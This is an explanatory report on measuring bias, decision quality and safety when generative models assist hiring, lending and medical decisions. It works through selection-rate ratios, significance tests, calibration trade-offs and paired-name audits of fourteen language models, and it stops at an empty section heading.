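# Measuring bias, safety and decision quality when generative AI is used for high-stakes decisions

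## What has to be measured when a generative model affects a high-stakes decision?

A high-stakes decision strongly affects a person's health, income, liberty or access to a service. Most of the examples come from hiring, lending and urgent medical care. Organisations have used software in such decisions for decades, mostly scoring models, which are statistical formulas that take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a number, such as a credit score, or a category. In the past few years, many organisations have added generative models, which produce text or other content in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are generative models. An organisation that uses a generative model in its decisions is a deployer. The company that built the model, usually a different one, is the developer.

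To find out whether generative models help or harm people, researchers have to decide what to measure, whom to measure it on, and what to compare it with. Work on scoring models produced many methods for this, but they depend on assumptions that often don't hold for generative models.

### How generative models differ from scoring models

ASTP (2025), the health technology office of the US government, uses the term "predictive AI" for statistical analysis and machine learning that classifies people or gives them a risk score. A hospital's sepsis model, for example, typically takes a patient's temperature, pulse and laboratory results, returns a risk score, and alerts a nurse if the score is above a cut-off. The same readings always give the same score, so a tester can run ten thousand old records through the model, count the errors, and get a fair idea of how it will perform on similar patients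 next month.

A generative model takes in free text, such as a résumé or a patient's description of their pain, and returns free text. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, point out that this output often does not map onto a decision. When a scoring model accepts or rejects applicants, a tester can compare its selection rate for each group, which is the share of the group's applicants it accepts, but there is no such rate to compare when a generative model writes a summary of each applicant's career.

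A model's answer can also change with the order of the résumés or the wording of the prompt, even when a recruiter would regard two prompts as equivalent. Chance also plays a part, so the same file can get different answers when it is submitted twice. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Users can often change this setting, and Zollo and colleagues showed that changing such sampling settings can change how fairly a model behaves.

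The model itself may also change. Most deployers rent or buy it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 85% of the hospitals using generative AI in a 2025 survey had models from third-party developers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers' AI is present in just over half of the systems that matter most to those firms. A supplier can retune or replace a hosted model, so within months a deployer may be running a different version from the one it tested.

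### Four roles in a decision

What a tester can measure depends on where the model sits in the decision.

The model may make the decision itself, as when an employer sets a résumé screener to reject every applicant who scores below 60 and nobody reads the rejected files. The model's output is then the outcome, so the older methods carry over fairly well.

The model may make recommendations to a professional. For example, a bank's model reads a loan file and suggests approval, and an underwriter decides whether to sign. The result then also depends on the underwriter, who may overrule good advice or accept bad advice. If the underwriter always follows the recommendation, the model is in effect making the decision, as in the first role.

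A generative model may affect a decision by summarising the file. For example, a nurse starting a night shift might read a model's one-page summary of each patient's chart and decide whom to see first. The summaries make no recommendations, but an omitted allergy can change what the nurse does.

A generative model may also advise the affected person directly. For example, someone with chest pain might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital or wait until morning. No professional sees the answer, and the outcome depends heavily on how the person describes the pain and whether they follow the advice.

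### How widely organisations use these models

Health care has the best figures, because the hospital survey had separate questions on generative and predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the country, and found that 77% used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put generative use at 31.5% a year earlier, but covered only AI integrated with the electronic health record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so this use roughly doubled within a year.

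Much of this use is only indirectly connected to decisions. The most common generative application, used by 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Models summarised charts for nursing handoff at 33% of hospitals, and 32% offered patients a chatbot. Hospitals also used AI for clinical decision support (54%), but that figure covers both predictive and generative tools. None of these figures includes people who consult a general-purpose chatbot at home.

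Estimates of AI use in hiring vary with who is surveyed. SHRM (2026), the US association of human resources professionals, lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses of AI in its field. In its December 2025 survey of 1,908 of these professionals, 39% said their human resources function had adopted AI and 27% reported its use in recruiting. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a much higher figure, from a 2026 survey of hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius. That survey could count a manager who uses a chatbot for one step of recruitment as a user, even if the employer has bought no screening system. Resume Genius also sells to anxious applicants, so it may have an interest in a high figure. The survey's most useful finding is that 6% of the managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review,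 which is close to the first role above. Neither survey separates generative models from other AI.

The evidence that generative AI is being used is weakest for lending. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found 54% of institutions piloting or using AI for credit risk modelling, but scoring models have long performed this task, so the figure is weak evidence of generative AI use. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority whose headline figure covers every kind of AI in every part of finance. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include most generative ones, made up 17% of AI use cases,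 but that figure is two years old and not specific to lending.

### Decision quality, fairness and safety

The running example is a résumé screener. An employer has several hundred applications for a software engineering job. It gives a language model the job description and each résumé, and asks for a score from 0 to 100, a "shortlist" or "reject" decision, or a choice between two candidates.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built and tested such screeners. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and had a model write, for each job, a résumé that met every required qualification and nothing more. They made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications and stronger ones by adding up to three preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 résumés. Four models with publicly available weights judged the résumés.

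Three effects of such a system need measuring. *Decision quality* is whether the decisions are correct, such as whether a hiring screener prefers applicants who meet the requirements over those who do not. *Fairness* is whether groups fare differently without good reason. Most of the dispute is about what counts as a good reason, since a gap in selection rates may reflect a licence the job requires or an unnecessary requirement. The next section gives the formulas. *Safety* is how often errors hurt people, and how badly. Two medical chatbots may each be wrong in one case out of fifty, but if one sends healthy people to hospital and the other tells people with heart attacks to stay at home, the second is much less safe.

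A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Roy and colleagues put different surnames on the same résumés, some associated with the castes and tribes that the Indian constitution protects and some not, and found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting. They also showed the models two résumés at a time and asked for the stronger candidate. All four models chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second, and two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. The two tests used the same models but different set-ups, with scores for the surname test and paired comparisons for the order test. Still, an employer who had seen only the surname result would not know whether the screener could pick the better engineer, because a screener that chose at random would also treat the surnames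 equally.

### The vocabulary of measurement

*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which a tester checks the model's answer. In medicine it may be a later, confirmed diagnosis. In lending it may be repayment, which is known only for people who got the loan. Hiring has almost no ground truth, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Roy and colleagues created their own by deleting the database experience from a résumé, so they knew which version was weaker. They also asked 15 experts to check the job criteria and the intended order of the résumés. Average agreement was 81%, so even this ground truth is open to some dispute.

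*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Zollo and colleagues describe a test that lacked it. They had five small language models summarise identical résumés under names typical of different racial groups, and graded the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text. Each model's scores were almost equal across the groups. Another language model, acting as the hiring manager, then used the summaries to choose whom to interview. With summaries from the model that had the best ROUGE score, the simulated manager picked white candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. The models are old and the manager was simulated, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to current products, but the result shows that equal word overlap is poor evidence of equal treatment.

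*Reliability* is whether a repeated measurement gives the same result. Roy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness, but answers can still vary between calls, so they ran every résumé through each model 20 times. A single run per résumé would have mixed that variation with the effect they were measuring.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. For the software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of the résumé in every run, including the version without three required qualifications. When the model was asked for a score instead, its average fell from 72.0 to 59.5 for the version without those qualifications. An auditor who tested only the yes-or-no format would conclude that the missing qualifications made no difference to the model's assessment, while testing only the scores would not reveal that the model shortlisted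 every version.

Judging whether a system is good or bad requires a *comparison group*. For fairness, this is usually another group of applicants. For decision quality and safety, it is whatever would happen without the model: a recruiter working alone, last year's software, or a patient searching the web. For example, a screener that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten is worse than the recruiters it replaced if they rejected one in twenty, but better if they rejected one in four. Human performance is also an imperfect standard. Roy and colleagues cite field studies that documented hiring discrimination in the United States and India.

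The last distinction is between testing a model and testing a *system in use*. An applicant never deals with the model alone. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes the layers around it: the supplier's safety filters, the deployer's standing instructions and document search, and the user's saved preferences. Each party usually sees and controls only its own layer. The layers can reinforce or cancel one another, so testing the parts separately may miss their combined effect.

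For the résumé screener, Roy and colleagues found the score cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switched between these models but kept its old cut-off would change who got an interview, even though its hiring criteria stayed the same. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, rules and permissions.

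### The ladder of evidence

Researchers have five main ways of gathering evidence about such a system. The methods that come closer to real decisions generally take more resources. They do not replace the others, because each method is used to answer a somewhat different question.

The lowest rung is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as the 210 résumés. Benchmarks are quick to repeat and let a buyer compare several models on equal terms. However, their cases are tidier than real files, and a published benchmark can end up in the next model's training text, so that model can score well because it has memorized the answers.

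A *paired-profile test*, also called a correspondence audit, gives the model the same file under names or labels that signal different groups. Because the files are otherwise identical, any difference in treatment must come from the name or label or from chance, and repeating the test can separate the two. No other measurement isolates the cause as cleanly. However, the test does not show whether either decision was right, and it misses disadvantages that arise from real differences between files, such as a career break for childcare.

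In *simulated use*, people work with the system on realistic but invented cases. Recruiters might read the screener's recommendations and then choose whom to interview. This is the first rung that includes the person in the loop, so it matters for models that recommend or summarise. Some researchers, including Zollo and colleagues, save money by replacing the person with a second language model, but the result then depends on how well that model imitates a recruiter. Using real participants also has a weakness, because they know that nobody's job is at stake.

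A *randomised trial* uses real cases. Researchers randomly assign applications or patients to a process with the model or one without it, then compare the outcomes. Because the two groups initially differ only by chance, a large enough difference in outcomes can be attributed to the model. Trials are slow and expensive, and a supplier may have replaced the model before the results appear. Detecting rare, severe errors also requires very large trials. A trial cannot replace a paired-profile test, because real applicants will hardly ever include two people who are identical except for their surnames.

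*Monitoring in service* begins after launch. The deployer tracks selection rates, complaints, cases in which staff overruled the model, and what happened to the people affected. This is the only method that covers the current version of the system on current applicants. However, it usually lacks a comparison group, and the employer's records don't show which good candidates the screener rejected, which are its worst mistakes.

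Many deployers measure little of this. In SHRM's survey, 56% of respondents said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Hospitals do better with their older predictive models. ASTP found that most hospitals evaluated these models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of the models they used.

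## How is unfairness in decisions calculated?

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures need only a list of decisions and each applicant's group. If the résumé screener shortlists 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the selection rates are 60% and 45%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.75. Some researchers instead report the difference between the rates, here 15 percentage points, and call it the *statistical parity difference*.

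Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Group B's ratio of 0.75 fails this *four-fifths rule*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, calls it a rule of thumb in its *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines. A low ratio is a reason to ask the employer for evidence that its selection method is job-related, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the calculation is still the usual starting point in research on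 hiring.

The result depends on which group's rate goes in the denominator. The EEOC divides by the highest selection rate, whichever group has it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides the disadvantaged group's rate by that of a privileged group. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models that act as decision-making agents, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50.0% of job applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The white men's ratio is 0.77 under the EEOC's method, which fails the rule because it is below 0.8. An auditor who had chosen white men as the privileged group would get 1.29 for the Black women and would see no problem if they looked only for values below 0.8.

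The result also depends on whether the tester counts favourable or unfavourable outcomes. In an EEOC example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, although the policy excludes Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. The EEOC would still count this as adverse impact, because the gap is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The same problem arises whenever the bad outcome is rare. If a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice to 2% of one group and 6% of another, the ratio of safe answers would be 0.96.

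### Testing whether chance explains the gap

Even a screener that ignored group membership would rarely produce identical selection rates. The *two-proportion z-test* compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that shared rate comes from pooling everyone: 165 of 300 applicants, or 0.55. The test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap for groups of this size:

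z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Group B's result fails the four-fifths rule and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of applicants affects z but not the ratio. If the screener had shortlisted 24 of 40 applicants from group A and 9 of 20 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 1.1. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60% and 55%, the ratio is 0.92 and z is about 7, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule, used alone, can lead to large errors in both directions.

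The EEOC gives an example of how a single hire can change the result in a small sample. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agency advises against enforcement based on such numbers alone. It also declines to rely mainly on significance tests, because they often miss a large, real difference in a small sample. The *AgentFairBench* result came from only 24 invented profiles, so the paper treats the ratio as a screening statistic.

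The sample size is easy to get wrong when testing a language model. Running one résumé through a model 20 times, as Roy and colleagues did, produces 20 readings of one applicant. Entering them in the formula as 20 applicants would make z too large.

### Measures that take qualifications into account

To tell whether a low impact ratio reflects misjudgement or a real difference in qualifications, a tester has to know which applicants were actually qualified.

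With that information, the tester can count two kinds of error. The *false-negative rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom the screener rejects, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists. A screener has *equal error rates*, also called equalized odds, if each rate is the same across groups. A looser standard, *equal opportunity*, requires only that qualified applicants in every group have the same chance of being shortlisted.

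*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) applied such measures to conventional scoring models, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest model had an impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, and the approval rate for creditworthy applicants was 16.5 percentage points lower in that group than among other applicants, although the model's inputs did not include the sensitive attributes. A neural network predicted default more accurately but had a worse ratio, 0.58. Giving some training cases more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 with a small loss of accuracy.

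*Calibration* is how closely scores match actual outcomes. If a screener's scores estimate the chance that an applicant is qualified, then about 80% of the applicants who score 80 should be qualified, in both group A and group B. For a yes-or-no decision, the corresponding figure is the *positive predictive value*, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.

A decision about a person meets the standard of *counterfactual fairness* if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Group membership may also have shaped the rest of the person's file. For example, a woman with a three-year career break might not have had one as a man, so the strict version of the test has to change the break as well as the name. This requires a model of how group membership affects the rest of the file, and researchers who disagree about those effects can reach different verdicts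 on the same decision. Paired-profile tests are narrower because they would leave the break in place.

Error rates and calibration depend on ground truth, which hiring mostly lacks. If the record of who was "qualified" comes from old performance reviews, any prejudice in those reviews passes into the measure. Selection rates are much easier to audit because they don't require such a record.

### Why the measures conflict

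In most real situations, no set of decisions can satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, though both seem reasonable. They conflict when groups differ in their *base rate*, which here is the share of applicants who are qualified.

Suppose a screener gives every applicant a score of either 80 or 20, and the employer shortlists everyone with an 80.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
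| Score of 80 | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | 16 qualified, 4 unqualified |
| Score of 20 | 10 qualified, 40 unqualified | 16 qualified, 64 unqualified |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False-negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of people who score 80 and 20% of people who score 20 are qualified. Yet a qualified applicant from group B is far more likely to miss the shortlist than one from group A. Most of group B scores 20, and those low scorers include half of the group's qualified members. The screener also fails the four-fifths rule, since it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4.

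No adjustment of the scores can remove the conflict entirely, because the quantities are tied together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with the identity that shows this. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FNR and FPR for the two error rates. The share of a group that is both qualified and shortlisted is p × (1 − FNR). For each such person, the shortlist also contains (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified people. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

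FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and about 0.47 for group B, so their false-positive rates cannot match unless prediction is perfect. In general, two groups can match on all three measures only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, apart from trivial cases such as a screener that shortlists nobody.

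*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a geometric version of the argument, using error rates averaged over the scores. On a graph with false positives on one axis and false negatives on the other, every calibrated model for a group lies on a straight line through the origin, and the group's base rate sets the slope. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where the model makes no errors. Both kinds of error fall as a model moves along its line toward the origin, so better information about applicants reduces both.

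An employer could equalise one error rate by using a different cut-off for each group. In an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lowers the second group's cut-off to 0.30, which brings its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. The drawback is that two applicants with the same score, just above 0.30, get different decisions because of their group.

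*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows a partial way out, which is to require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions made from them. For example, a screener might shortlist 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups above. About 65% of those shortlisted from group B would be qualified, against 80% from group A. The screener could accurately give the shortlisted applicants a score of 65 in group B and 80 in group A, and both scores would clear a cut-off of 50. But a recruiter who saw only the word "shortlist" would have a less reliable signal for group B.

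The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated and, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), demonstrated this. Both findings could be correct because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

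Researchers disagree about which measure to give up. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sets out the choice, noting that "you can't have it all" in such cases. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. The table partly supports that view, because the groups' false-positive rates differ even though the screener's scores mean the same thing in both. However, a qualified person from group B still faces a higher risk of rejection, which calibrated scores do not remove.

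*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice of measure on how the result will be used, which seems the most workable approach. If a doctor reads a score and applies one cut-off, calibration makes the score usable. If a positive result only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, so false-negative rates should match across groups. When the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive means holding a person who would not have offended, so there is a stronger case for equal false-positive rates.

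### How pooling can hide or create a gap

A tester also has to decide which decisions to count together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
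|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, in opposite directions, and the pooled figures show perfect equality.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants from either group and another accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and group B's numbers are reversed, the overall selection rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, a ratio of 0.54. The gap might still deserve attention, for instance if recruiters steered people towards different jobs, but it is not evidence that the screener treats the groups differently.

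The EEOC advises calculating adverse impact separately for each job. It looks first at the whole selection process for that job and usually examines individual steps only if the overall results show a gap. A screener that disadvantages one group could therefore escape scrutiny if later interviews favoured the same group. The agency compares men with women and racial groups with one another, but does not require a separate check on combined groups such as Black women.

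### One vendor's decisions, pooled and separate

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations.

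Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No other racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. This matched the vendor's earlier analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found it against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which had received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

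The researchers corrected these figures for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Before correction, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact. After correction, 82 did (10.6%). The researchers note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can investigate a single employer.

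Flagged positions tended to be popular, which explains how a tenth of positions could account for a quarter of applications. A significance test is also more likely to detect a gap where there are many applicants, so some smaller positions with equally large gaps probably went unflagged. The Stanford summary gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one flagged position.

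Measured adverse impact increases when race and gender are combined. Positions with adverse impact against Black women had received 43.8% of Black women's applications. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the test compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and splitting people into more groups tends to raise that rate.

The vendor had aimed to prevent such gaps by removing bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven models were built under that constraint. But a model can meet a fairness target during development and still miss it with the people who apply for a particular job.

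The results are uncertain, partly because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect to undercount the problem as a result, since many affected people and positions drop out of the analysis. But if the people who answered differ from those who did not, the measured gaps could be too large or too small. The study also did not measure job performance, so it cannot show whether the games identified better workers or whether a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. It does not include employers' final decisions either. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection because each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, too many for staff to read.

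### Applicants rejected everywhere

A person can also be rejected by many employers without belonging to a disadvantaged group. This pattern is visible in the pymetrics data, which track each applicant across companies. Twelve of the games were common to all positions, the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, and 42 models served positions at more than one company. As a result, four employers could all assess an applicant using the same set of game results.

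Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so the figure would have been about 3% if every position had rejected at that rate, independently of the others. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate and found that, at every number of applications, more people were rejected by all the positions they applied to than the baseline predicted. Their headline figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, represents only about 20 of 522 people. The four-position figure is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 applicants.

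Shared screening could explain the excess, but so could differences in applicant quality, since separate recruiters would also have tended to reject the same weaker applicants. For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline. However, the economists had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could make real rejections coincide. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the excess.

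A simulation better shows what applicants could do. The researchers used 495 of the vendor's models to score gameplay from 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was unsuitable for every position by the vendor's own standard. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected with their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

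### What carries over to generative models

The pymetrics models were conventional classifiers that scored how applicants played games. They did not read résumés or generate text, so the 10.6% figure does not estimate how often a language model would produce adverse impact. The lesson about pooling still applies, because the calculation uses only the decisions and the applicants' groups. If a vendor sold the same language-model screener to a hundred employers, each employer's job description and instructions could produce a different gap.

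When a job has too few applicants for a reliable result, the EEOC suggests looking at a longer period. This needs care with generative models, because the underlying model may change during that period. If the supplier replaced it in March, figures for the whole year would combine results from two different screeners, and a gap against one group before March could cancel out a gap in its favour afterwards.

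## Do models treat identical applicants and patients differently by group?

### From field experiments to language models

Economists ran paired-profile tests on employers long before anyone ran them on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each under a name common among either white or Black Americans. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

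The later, larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a smaller gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports it as 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues report 1.6 points, which they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. These figures are the human baseline for judging whether a model is fairer or less fair than a recruiter.

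To test the résumé screener in the same way, a tester makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. The tester sends each copy to the model in a separate request, with the same job, instructions and settings, and records both answers. The model may accept both copies, reject both, accept only the one with the white name, or accept only the one with the Black name. The tester repeats this with many résumés, jobs and names, because any two names may differ in ways unrelated to race.

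A human recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so field experiments usually compare average callback rates. A model normally retains nothing between requests, so a tester can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the two decisions directly. The test also costs little to run. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models, using 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and fictional applicants created with the Kline experiment's method. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

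### McNemar's test

The two-proportion z-test in the last section assumes that the two groups contain different people. In a paired-profile test, each applicant appears in both groups, so the usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs whose two copies got different decisions (the discordant pairs).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs got the same answer twice. In the other 1,396 pairs, the model accepted only the white name 953 times and only the Black name 443 times. The gap in acceptance rates is the difference between these counts divided by all the pairs:

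(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

If the model did not favour either group's names, the discordant pairs should split about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b and c for the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. But each posting supplied four pairs, and pairs from the same posting are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 random samples of whole postings and recalculated the gap for each. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

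McNemar's test detects whether decisions favour one group, but not how often the name changed the decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. gpt-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences split 1,382 to 1,421, so the gap between groups was close to zero. An applicant whose name changed the decision would still have reason to complain. Some of the changes may be random, but the study did not measure how often a model changed its answer when the same prompt was repeated.

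### Results for fourteen models

The table lists the models in order of the release dates Gao and colleagues give. A positive gap favours white or male names, and a negative gap favours Black or female names. The gender results come from 48,048 pairs per model.

| Model | "Yes" rate in race test | "Yes" to white name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
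| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
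| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the fourteen models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Seven later models favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The small gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant after that correction, and the other four models showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no gap.

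Most of these gaps are well within the limit set by the four-fifths rule. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, had an impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is the exception. The model accepted only a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.8 points gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in acceptance rates between white and Black names is also hard to compare with the gap among human recruiters. Gao and colleagues note that it exceeds the 1.6 points they attribute to the Kline experiment, but it is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Keita and colleagues cite. The model accepted 91% of applicants, whereas the employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one in ten. When nearly everyone is accepted, a two-point gap barely changes an applicant's chance of acceptance, but it means that the model rejected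 applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

### Has the bias reversed?

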